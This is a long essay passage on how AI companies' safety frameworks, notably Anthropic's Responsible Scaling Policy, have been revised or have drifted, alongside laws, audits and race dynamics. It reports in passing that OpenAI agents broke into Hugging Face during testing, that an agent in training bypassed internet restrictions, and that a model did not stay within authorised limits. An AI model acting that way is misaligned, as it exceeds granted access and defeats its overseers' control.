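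METR, a California non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, spent part of 2026 studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It concluded that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but called it "plausible" that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on the project, interpreted her colleagues' findings in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

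On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic told US securities regulators that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the filing, in which Anthropic based the decision on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The newsletter lists a bot as co-author, normally a reason for caution, but it links to the filing, and Cotra quotes an earlier version in which Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. A day before the filing, Anthropic judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold on its own, though it called this uncertain.

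The February rewrite therefore had practical consequences within nine months. Under the old policy, this level of ability required safeguards beyond ASL-3, and Anthropic would have had to pause if it could not provide them. The new policy imposes substantial duties, none of which requires a pause: Anthropic must pursue ambitious security projects, keep and analyse records of its AI development, test its models for harmful tendencies and publish the results.

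### Anthropic's defence

When Anthropic (2026) announced the rewrite, it argued that its original plan had partly worked. The ASL-3 requirements had pushed it to build better filters, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks within months. But Anthropic had also hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, and it had not.

One reason was that it was much harder than expected to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high either. Anthropic also supported a long trial in a real laboratory, but the results were ambiguous, and by the time such studies end, more powerful models are available.

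Anthropic also thought that no company could meet the highest requirements alone. It cited a report by RAND, a US research institute, which judged that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need government help. Anthropic argued that if one careful company paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It conceded that this had not yet happened, which means it lowered its commitment in response to what it expected its rivals to do.

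Anthropic said it could have defined the higher safety levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. The argument has some merit, because Anthropic changed its rule in public and gave its reasons, whereas NASA's waivers concealed how far the agency's practice had moved.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, defended it at length. Williams and Freund report his side's argument that strict triggers discourage honesty. If declaring that a model has crossed a threshold means paying for very costly safeguards or stopping work, a company has a reason to conclude that the model falls just short, which would mislead readers about the danger.

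Anthropic's decisions in 2026 fit this argument. In February, when a positive finding would have brought new duties, it judged that its model fell short, though it called the case difficult. In November, when the consequences were milder, it declared the higher threshold met before any single model had reached it. But by then METR had just published its findings, and Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, which gives a company legal reasons to disclose risks. AI had also progressed for nine months, so a positive finding may have been correct in November but not in February.

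Taken far enough, the argument also implies that the most honest system would be one in which thresholds trigger nothing, because any consequence gives a company some reason not to declare that a threshold has been crossed. Letting someone outside the company decide would address the same incentive and keep the safeguards.

### The charge of broken promises

Critics object more to how Anthropic had described its old standard than to the new one. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, collects their arguments. When a commenter complained that the original policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the commenter must not have read it. He quoted the company's commitment to pause whenever it could not comply with its safety procedures.

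Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Some said they were ready to pause if they could not protect their models from state-backed hackers. He thinks the company benefited, because people who might have criticised its staff for building dangerous technology accepted the policy as a reason not to. He also thinks the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he wants the company held accountable for having made the promise.

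Anthropic's defenders reply that the policy always allowed for revision. It also contained an escape clause from the start. In 2023 the clause covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. From version 2.0 it covered any rival about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Hubinger has since said he meant only that the policy drew clear lines, not that they would never move. Sam Bowman, another Anthropic researcher, accepted that the company had misjudged how governments and rivals would behave.

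The escape clause weakens the charge but does not refute it. To use the clause, a company would have had to judge that a particular rival was about to cross a particular line. Anthropic instead dropped the commitment in advance, for all rivals. The evidence about what employees said in private is mostly one side's recollection, but Hubinger's comment was public, and few readers would have taken it to mean that the company could withdraw the commitment when it became hard to keep.

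Ruben Bloom, whom Mowshowitz quotes, describes an earlier episode. He says Anthropic employees told him in 2022 that the company would not push forward the frontier of AI abilities, and that after it did, they pointed to the scaling policy as the reason not to worry. Other critics, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, had never believed in the policy and took its end as confirmation of their doubts.

### Two researchers who changed their minds

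Williams and Freund at first disliked version 3.0, mainly because it made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, but they became more positive on closer reading. As they see it, Anthropic had three options. It could keep the commitment and pause, which it thought would make it fall behind. It could keep the commitment and use the escape clause, which would tempt it to argue that its models added little risk. Or it could drop the commitment openly and offer more transparency, which is the option they prefer.

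They admit that they were less troubled than others partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause. If they were right, the stated standard was already well above the one in use, and the rewrite narrowed the gap by lowering the stated one. This made the company more honest and its behaviour easier for the public to predict. But a stated standard above current practice can also improve practice. Anthropic's own account of how ASL-3 led it to build better filters is the strongest argument against giving up the harder requirements.

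The two researchers also doubt that a Risk Report admitting high risk would get the same reaction as a pause, which would have been a credible signal that the danger was real. They worry that other companies might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks without adding anything in return. Anthropic still judges its own progress and decides what to withhold, which the researchers call "grading its own homework".

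METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) supports that last concern. The non-profit disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what had sped up Anthropic's research would help others go faster. He may be right, but readers have to take the most important part of the assessment on trust.

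### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. The company would score models from low to critical on several kinds of danger and release only those that scored medium or below after safeguards. In April 2025 it reduced the scale to two levels, high and critical. A model with high capability now needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before release, and a model with critical capability also needs them during development. OpenAI may now also adjust its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards.

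The new wording gives OpenAI more discretion, since people can disagree about whether a risk is sufficiently small. OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion, the ability of models to change people's beliefs, as a category of catastrophic danger. It left persuasion to its usage policies, which do not use thresholds.

Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI planned to rewrite its safety rules again (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*). In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. A rewrite after a failure does not always make rules stricter. Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy also followed a review of failures, and it relaxed some of the rules that the company had failed to follow.

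Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. In September 2025 it added a threshold for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from the risks tracked in its own framework. So at least one company has extended its stated standard.

Google's practice was weaker. In 2023 it and other companies promised the White House that they would publish safety reports on significant new models. TechCrunch (2025), in *Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports*, found that Google had released its leading model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, without one. Google replied that the release was experimental, and it published a report some weeks later. The public was using the model before outsiders could read about its risks, though the delay did not break a threshold.

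### Grades and testing time

Independent graders do not report a steady decline. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, asks a panel of experts to grade companies for its *AI Safety Index*.

| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C− | C |

The grades rose during a year in which Anthropic and OpenAI both relaxed parts of their frameworks. The index covers much more than frameworks, including how companies treat whistleblowers and how much they publish, and its questions changed between editions, so it is a poor measure of change over time. However, all three companies stayed below a B, so they improved from a level the graders considered low.

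The evidence is clearer that companies allow less time for testing than they used to. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*, that staff and outside testers had only days to examine new OpenAI models, down from months. OpenAI tested GPT-4 for about six months before releasing it in 2023. The company responded that automated tests had made the process more efficient. That could explain some of the reduction, but testers also need time to find dangers that nobody has thought to automate a test for.

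### Models that companies held back in 2026

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each voluntarily delayed valuable products several times, so competition does not simply push standards down.

According to *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. After an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access in September, OpenAI paused all other training and testing of its most capable models that involved tool use, according to *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026). *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) reported that OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits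 in internal tests.

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the company's most striking delay, which did not follow an incident. Anthropic had put off pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to at least January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that staff used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in the company's internal systems. Anthropic had also recently paused the general release of new frontier models. It will now wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve future ones.

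Anthropic's published policy does not seem to have required these delays. They are what the company would have done under its old commitment, which it never applied and had given up nine months earlier. Williams and Freund expected that Anthropic would not pause. That looks too pessimistic for delays of weeks, but a six-week delay does not show how the company would behave if safety required a year-long one.

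Amodei announced a 14-day waiting period in the same post in which he recommended one of 60 to 90 days. In one respect this is the opposite of drift, because he published a standard that his own company misses by at least 46 days. As long as he keeps recommending the longer period, people can see the shortfall and press him on it.

In September, Amodei also committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI followed. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that the evaluators have since begun work at Anthropic. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, counters that neither company has given them the full access it promised, because both have intellectual property to protect. If so, the companies fell short of their stated standard within about two months. Even partial access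 gives outsiders more than they had in 2025, when most of what they knew about internal models came from the companies themselves.

The delays do not show what motivates the companies. OpenAI's followed embarrassing failures, and Anthropic's came around its stock-market listing, when investors and regulators were watching closely. In Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, points to both the weakened policy and Anthropic's heavy spending on speeding up its own research. Amodei responds by listing costly choices, including strict filters on biology and an earlier delay to a model called Mythos. Mowshowitz agrees that these were very costly, but thinks that in several cases the company had little choice.

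### Revision or drift?

The five questions for telling revision from drift have different answers for different changes, so a single verdict on "AI safety standards" would leave out most of what happened.

Anthropic's changes differ most clearly on the question of evidence. It justified both the exclusion of insiders and its May 2026 revision of the threshold for new kinds of biological weapon with arguments about how harm would occur. Previously, a model met that threshold if it could significantly help expert-backed teams with weapons far deadlier than COVID-19. Now it has to be able to stand in for one of the world's few leading specialists, but the harm need only be comparable to COVID-19. One part of the test became stricter and the other laxer, as often happens in honest revision. By contrast, Anthropic dropped the pause and the requirement to resist theft by states because they were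 too hard to meet alone, and it never claimed to have found that the danger was smaller.

The companies plainly had an interest in the changes they made to their own standards. Anthropic's chief executive and its officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and its board approves them after consulting the trust. The three most important changes (the longer interval, the removal of the lower research threshold and the end of the pause commitment) all made it easier for the company to keep working. OpenAI's April 2025 revision also made it easier for that company to keep working.

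Rules on what Anthropic must do before it may proceed have mostly loosened since 2023, while rules on what it must disclose have mostly tightened. Someone who cares whether a dangerous model gets built will see a long decline in standards, but someone who thinks governments have to solve the problem, and need information to do so, will see progress.

Anthropic has relaxed its standards around the time they became hard to meet more often than chance would suggest. It lengthened the interval between tests after missing a deadline, excluded more insiders from its security requirements in the month it had to guard against them, and abolished a research threshold two weeks after struggling to show that its model was below it. Some of this is to be expected when a limit starts to restrict a company. But removing the research threshold is the hardest change to defend, because Anthropic could have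 kept it and admitted that it was uncertain whether the model was below it.

Usually one can only guess whether anyone would choose the new standard afresh, but Anthropic has answered the question in writing. Its policy has a column of industry-wide recommendations, which sets out what the company believes safety would require, including security that can withstand states, next to a column of what it will do alone. Anthropic therefore knows that its commitments fall short of what it would choose if every competitor had to follow the same rules. Neither Meadows' jogger nor NASA's engineers knew this about their own standards. Anthropic is more like the hockey player who thought it was foolish to play without a helmet but did so anyway.

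## What keeps lowered AI safety standards low, and what could raise them

After an AI company relaxes a safety rule, the pressures that led it to do so usually remain. Rivals keep releasing models, tests keep going out of date, and the time between models tends to shrink. Several new laws take their content from the companies' own rules, so they may not keep standards from falling. Some forces push standards back up, and most proposed remedies would strengthen one of them.

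### Promises that depend on rivals

A competitor-contingent commitment is a promise whose force depends on what rival companies do. Anthropic moved towards this kind of commitment in October 2024, when it widened its escape clause from extreme emergencies to any case where a careless rival was about to cross a threshold. Williams and Freund recount that Anthropic also said it would press the US government to act in such a case.

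OpenAI's own clause, from April 2025, lets it adjust its requirements in response to a careless rival, but with conditions. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the danger had really changed, to announce the adjustment, and to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Two companies with this clause could not keep lowering each other's safeguards indefinitely, because they cannot both be more protective than the other. But a reckless third company could lead both to weaken their safeguards to just above its own level.

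Both clauses set a high standard that the company may lower when a rival behaves badly. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now starts from a lower standard and raises it when rivals behave well or are far behind. Its main terms apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated AI research.

| What Anthropic knows about its rivals | What it promises to do |
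|---|---|
| No rival will soon have a highly capable model | Make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay its work until it can, or until it loses its lead |
| Every rival with such a model, or close to one, has strong safeguards | Match or exceed them, and delay its work until it can |
| One rival has a better safeguard that would cost Anthropic no more | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
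| A rival is careless, or Anthropic cannot tell | Follow its ordinary plans, though it says it would strongly consider pausing |

The change matters most when a company knows little about its rivals. Such a company had no grounds for lowering its standard under the old clause, but under the new terms it has no grounds for raising it. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

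Anthropic's promise to match careful rivals also depends on all of them being careful, so one careless company is enough to release Anthropic from it. Suppose five companies are close to the frontier and each has an 80% chance of having strong safeguards. If these chances are independent, all five will have them only about a third of the time.

The promise to be careful while leading has a different weakness, because it expires when rivals catch up. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei puts the gap between leading American companies at only a few months. A lead that short may never count as clear, and even if it did, it could allow only a few months of delay. In November Anthropic announced that it had met the research threshold, based on models it expects to build. The promise covers models that the company will "imminently develop", so whether the promise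 now applies depends mainly on what Anthropic concludes about its lead.

These clauses can also raise standards. If every leading company promised to match the others' safeguards, a single improvement could spread through the industry without a regulator. Amodei believes that something like this already happens. He says he asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and that after a few do, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top".

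His evidence is his own recollection, though the public record partly supports it. Eleven companies copied the idea of a safety framework, and OpenAI matched Anthropic's pledge on embedded evaluators. Both steps were smaller sacrifices than stopping work on a model. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic also draws rivals into the race to build more powerful AI, and he doubts that the safety practices it spreads are good enough to offset this. He also suspects that some recruits praise a practice mainly to show that they fit in.

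### When rivals can see each other's progress

Anthropic's promise to be careful while it leads resembles a result in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman's mathematical model of teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random level of skill between 0 and a maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, there is a 30% chance of a disaster that ruins everybody.

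If two teams know each other's skill and each thinks losing is as bad as a disaster, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead, such as 0.4 for a lead of 0.4. If it were more cautious, the other team could overtake it and still keep some precautions. At 0.4, the other team could overtake only by dropping all its precautions, which would make disaster certain, so it would gain nothing by doing so. If neither team leads, both drop all their precautions.

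The three authors found that teams tend to take more risks when they know more about their own skill and their rivals'. Working through their equations for two teams gives these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Skill from 0 to 4; losing is as bad as disaster | Skill from 0 to 1; losing is as bad as disaster | Skill from 0 to 1; a rival's safe win is worth half one's own |
|---|---|---|---|
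| Nobody's skill, not even its own | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own skill | 8% | 67% | 56% |
| Both teams' skill | 23% | 67% | 42% |

In the first column, skill matters much more than haste. Teams that know neither team's skill expect skill to decide the race, so they have little reason to cut corners. Once they know they are equally skilled, haste becomes the only way to win. In the third column, knowing both teams' skill is safer than knowing only one's own, so more information does not always add risk. But knowing neither team's skill was safest in all three columns.

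This affects how much AI companies should reveal. In November METR published how fast Anthropic's models were improving, information that could make a rival hurry. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic gave a related reason for the company's redactions, although he also admitted to a commercial motive. But a company that wants to match its rivals' precautions needs to know what those precautions are. In the model, only information about skill is dangerous, which suggests publishing as much as possible about safeguards and less about how to build faster AI models. The two are hard to separate, since nobody can judge whether a safeguard is strong enough without knowing the capabilities it has to contain.

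The model has one race, one winner and no regulator, and the teams cannot make agreements. Real companies race repeatedly and can bargain. The model still gives a reason to doubt that openness alone will make competitors careful.

### Thresholds that nobody can measure precisely

Safety frameworks rely on companies being able to tell when a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic now describes a "zone of ambiguity", in which its models have come close to a threshold but no test can show whether they have crossed it.

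Anthropic has both tightened and loosened its standards when evidence was unclear. In May 2025, when it could not rule out that a model would help people to make weapons, it applied the stricter ASL-3 protections as a precaution. In February 2026, two weeks after struggling to rule out that a model had crossed the lower research threshold, it abolished that threshold. The company described the cost of ASL-3 as reasonable, whereas the research threshold led towards safeguards that it thought no company could provide alone. When evidence is unclear, the safeguards that would follow from a positive finding may therefore influence the decision more than the evidence does.

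The remaining research threshold requires the pace of AI progress to double. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic's August Risk Report had put the acceleration at less than double, but METR calculated that figures in the unpublished version implied a factor of 1.97, according to Zinner. Even so, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by mid-July, while Cotra leaned towards thinking it had.

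Estimates like these can honestly support either verdict, so much depends on the burden of proof. A company that had to treat a threshold as crossed until it could rule this out would have acted as soon as the top of the range passed 2, while one that waited for proof would still be waiting, because the bottom of the range is 1.5. Thiokol's engineers lost the argument over Challenger's launch when their managers began requiring proof that launching was unsafe instead of proof that it was safe. Anthropic's November announcement was closer to precaution, because the company acted on what it expected without waiting for a proven doubling.

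Outdated tests make the problem worse. When Anthropic stopped prescribing its testing methods in 2024, it gained more room for judgement, even though finding a dangerous capability would slow its own work. As models passed the easy tests, Anthropic had to rely more on that judgement.

Outside review is the obvious way to counter this drift, but Anthropic's own people decide whether the conditions for a compulsory review are met. The company decides whether a model is highly capable, and its chief executive, responsible scaling officer, board or trust can each declare a report "significantly redacted". The trust can also request a review, so at least one body outside the chain of command can start one.

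### Laws that hold companies to their own rules

In September 2025, California passed SB 53, the first US law aimed specifically at the safety of frontier models. It took effect in January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes the same duty, according to Davis Polk, another law firm. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, also calls for each signatory to write a framework.

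Each of these turns a voluntary promise into one that a government can check, but the company writes most of the content. The law applies to the gap between the company's framework and its conduct, which the company can close by behaving better or by promising less. Management writers' diagram of drifting goals shows the same two options, and here too rewriting the standard is quicker.

Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties and keeps its more ambitious Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Nathan Calvin complains that the compliance framework is weaker and has no binding provisions on the models Anthropic uses internally. Mowshowitz thinks the company has shown that it will submit one document for the law and write another "for real".

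There is an innocent explanation for using separate documents. California defines catastrophic risk by specific amounts of harm, whereas Anthropic's voluntary policy is about existential threats and the breakdown of global systems, so a single document would suit neither purpose well. Even so, when a company is legally required to comply with whatever it publishes, its lawyers have a reason to keep its boldest promises out of the legal document.

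The size of the penalty affects how strong that reason is. California's fines stop at $1 million per violation. A company only just large enough to face them, with $500 million in annual revenue, takes in $1 million in under 18 hours, so the fine alone would hardly change its behaviour. Bad publicity or a whistleblower's complaint might have more effect.

California's law gives some protection against companies quietly lowering their standards. A company must review its framework every year, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It can still lower its standards, but it has to date the decision and give reasons that outsiders can examine.

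The EU code goes further in that signatories promise to proceed with a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable, which resembles the pause commitment that Anthropic dropped. But each signatory proposes its own criteria for acceptable risk. The EU's regulators can question those criteria. Without that power, each company could largely decide how strict its promise was.

### Rules that loosen as progress speeds up

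New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The governor signed it that December, the legislature amended it the following March, and companies must start complying about 18 months after the original vote. According to METR's account in The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. At that pace, it would train a dozen or so in 18 months.

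A reinforcing loop drives this. Better models help researchers build the next model sooner, which leaves less time to test the one before it. METR found no significant bottleneck that would stop the acceleration. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports Anthropic's warning to investors that AI could speed up its development of models faster than the company can develop and test safety measures.

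Rules that use calendar time weaken when AI progress speeds up, even if nobody amends them. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. If its models now improve as much in one year as they used to in two, a six-month interval covers as much progress as a twelve-month interval did before. Anthropic openly doubled the time between evaluations in October 2024, and faster progress has since had a similar effect without an announcement.

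External studies face the same problem. METR examined Anthropic's data from mid-August to late October, and the company finished training new models during the study. Any outside assessment will lag a little behind the models that matter most, unless the company has to wait for it.

The waiting period of 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends would directly counter the drift to lower standards. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), he would also let the responsible agency extend the wait. That matters because more and more progress would fit into a fixed 60 days as development sped up. Defining the wait by what testers have to finish would avoid this problem, but it would give companies an incentive to make the tests short.

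### After a withdrawn promise

When Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, it lost some of its readers' trust, as Williams and Freund observed. Losing trust can also make a company's later promises less worth keeping. Suppose a promise brings a company goodwill worth 10 if people fully believe it, and keeping it costs 8, so the company gains by keeping it. If people have been let down before and only half believe the next promise, it brings goodwill worth 5 and still costs 8, so the company does better to break it or never make it. If the company does break it, people's doubts prove correct.

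Lost trust is a particular problem for commitments that depend on what competitors do. A rival asked to match Anthropic's precautions has to believe that Anthropic will still be taking them next year, and the earlier reversal gives the rival an excuse to wait.

Companies can rebuild trust by making sacrifices, and the delays of 2026 probably helped. Liability for false statements may help more. In October, Anthropic told investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had already occurred, and on 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages. Investors, who can sue over misleading statements, learned first. A safety policy that carried similar liability would be easier to believe, though lawyers would make it more cautious and less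 informative.

### A minimum that companies cannot rewrite

If standards fall because companies measure themselves by their own past or by their rivals, a legal minimum ought to stop the fall at a known level. California's SB 1047 would have set one by forbidding companies to release models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Its milder successor, SB 53, relies on disclosure. New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act with a similar ban, but the final version left it out.

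Andrews, writing for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that New York's changes followed pressure from the technology industry. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths, so that a first violation can cost a company $1 million instead of $10 million, and a later one $3 million instead of $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Supporters could reply that companies now face one consistent standard in two large states, and that New York gave up a rule it might never have been able to enforce. California's law became the model for others, as with car exhausts, but this time New York had to relax its own rule to copy it.

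Neither ban ever took effect, so there is no record of how well a ban would work. Its weakness would be the word "unreasonable", which a court would have to interpret using the same ambiguous tests that companies struggle with, though the company would no longer make the decision alone.

New York might still raise its minimum standard through rules. The office that enforces the RAISE Act can adopt rules to implement it, as IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* explains. Rules can become stronger or weaker faster than statutes can. But because the act is a disclosure law, the office probably cannot add a ban that legislators removed.

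Amodei now asks for a federal minimum standard that would let authorities block the training or release of a model that lacks the safeguards its abilities require, and leave states free to go further in most areas. Like the hockey players who wanted a helmet rule, he is asking to be bound along with his rivals, which counts in Anthropic's favour. But earlier in the autumn, a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress leaked. According to Calvin, it would have overridden significant parts of state law and made it very hard for the federal government to block a model. Mowshowitz thought it was stronger than a rival bill in some ways and weaker in others, and not clearly better than passing nothing. Anthropic may have changed its position since then, or it may ask for more in public than in its drafts. The bill it supports when Congress votes will be better evidence of its position than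 the essay or the draft.

### Auditors, and who chooses them

After Columbia, investigators wanted to give control over waivers to people with no launch schedule to keep. An auditor of AI companies would need similar independence, and METR's work at Anthropic shows what a voluntary arrangement can achieve. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, although companies give it free access to their models. METR read an uncensored Risk Report and told the public that the published version understated the acceleration of AI development, which would have been harder for an internal reviewer to do.

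But Anthropic invited METR and could redact its report. METR kept only the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether they affected its findings, which is better than no disclosure.

Borrowers pay the credit rating agencies that rate them, and AI auditors could face the same conflict of interest if auditing became a business. If AI companies could choose among paid auditors, a strict one would lose clients to a lenient one. Anthropic's policy tries to avoid this by ruling out reviewers with a financial interest in the company and by requiring its trust to approve them. A regulator that assigned auditors and collected the fees would protect better against this problem. Amodei's plan comes close to that by leaving testing to public agencies or government-licensed organisations.

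Auditing helps most when someone other than the company has set the minimum standard. Anthropic commissions a yearly review of whether it has followed its own procedures, but the review does not cover outcomes. In a review like this, an auditor could certify that a company had carried out every step of a framework too weak to prevent harm. Without an outside minimum, auditing keeps a company honest about its conduct but does not stop it from lowering the standard.

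### The White House accord and Europe's power to fine

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and the companies face no legal penalty for ignoring it.

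The accord covers several leading rivals at once, which no single company's policy can do. It could also help bring into effect Anthropic's promise to match careful rivals, which applies only when Anthropic has strong evidence about their safeguards. The auditors could supply that evidence by publishing comparable findings. If they reported privately to each company's board, the accord would change much less. Rivalry also continued after the signing. Calvin notes Anthropic's later comment that "you can't do safety from second place".

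The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents, evaluate models, require a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. The Act provided for fines on makers of general-purpose models from August 2026, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with annual sales of €50 billion could face a fine of €1.5 billion, more than a thousand times California's limit for one violation.

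The Commission can impose large fines, but it still has to decide what to punish. If a company follows its own framework and the framework turns out to be too weak, the Commission has to argue that the criteria were inadequate from the start. To do that, its staff need to understand the models about as well as the company does. Because the Commission regulates products on the European market, it also has less power over a model that a company uses only in its own laboratories in California.

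### Reporting accidents

Incident reports could supply evidence that is harder to dispute than a contested test, because they describe events that have already happened. SB 53 gives companies 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's emergency office, or 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). New York, which acted later, set a stricter limit of 72 hours for ordinary cases.

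How much the reports reveal depends on how an incident is defined. In New York, an incident can include a model subverting its developer's controls, but not during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". The exception is sensible, since testers provoke bad behaviour on purpose and should not have to report it every time they succeed. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. One could argue that the exception would not apply, because the test was meant to elicit hacking and not an escape from OpenAI's controls. A company that wanted to avoid reporting would argue that it does apply.

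At NASA, reports of damage accumulated for years while engineers explained each one. Reporting will raise standards only if an incident obliges someone to act. A regulator could require a company to treat an unexplained incident as a failure of its safeguards until the company finds the cause, as Feynman thought NASA should have done with the O-rings. California will publish only anonymous, combined information from the incident reports it receives, so the public may see a trend without learning which companies are responsible.

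### Rules that go out of date, and development that moves abroad

Anthropic's main objection to fixed rules is that detailed lists of controls become "overly rigid" as AI changes. One example is already in California and New York law, which defines a frontier model partly by whether its training used more than 10²⁶ calculations. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, as in Anthropic's illustration, a developer could in three years match a model at today's limit with one twenty-seventh of the computing power. The law would not cover the new model.

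This is a good reason to keep revising the numbers, but a weaker reason to leave the whole standard to the companies. A law can set a fixed requirement, for instance that a model must not significantly help a novice make a biological weapon, and let a regulator update the tests. The regulator would have to publish its changes and answer for them, and should review limits that have become too lax as well as those that companies complain about.

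A national rule might also push development abroad, much as a strict state can lose a factory to its neighbour. A rule on sales in the United States is harder to escape, since few AI developers would give up American customers. But much of the danger that concerns Amodei comes from models that companies use internally to build better ones, and a sales rule does not cover an overseas laboratory that uses its best model only internally.

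China is the main worry here. Amodei estimates that American models are six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If a US law imposed a 60-day wait twice a year, and each wait delayed American companies by the full 60 days, they would lose about four months of their lead each year, and the lead would last between a year and a half and three years. The actual loss would probably be smaller, since researchers could keep working with older models during the wait. It could be larger if Chinese companies also sped up.

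The United States could therefore maintain a national minimum safety standard for a while without an international agreement. The few months separating American rivals constrain companies much more. Careful companies cannot escape that constraint alone, but Congress could relax it for all of them at once.

A longer slowdown would need China's agreement. The White House has established a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. The hotline may help the two governments avoid misreading an accident, but it does not limit what either country builds. An agreement on pace would need inspectors who could check training inside the other country's companies. By the logic of the race model, their reports would be safest if they confirmed that each side was keeping to the limits without revealing exactly how far ahead either was.
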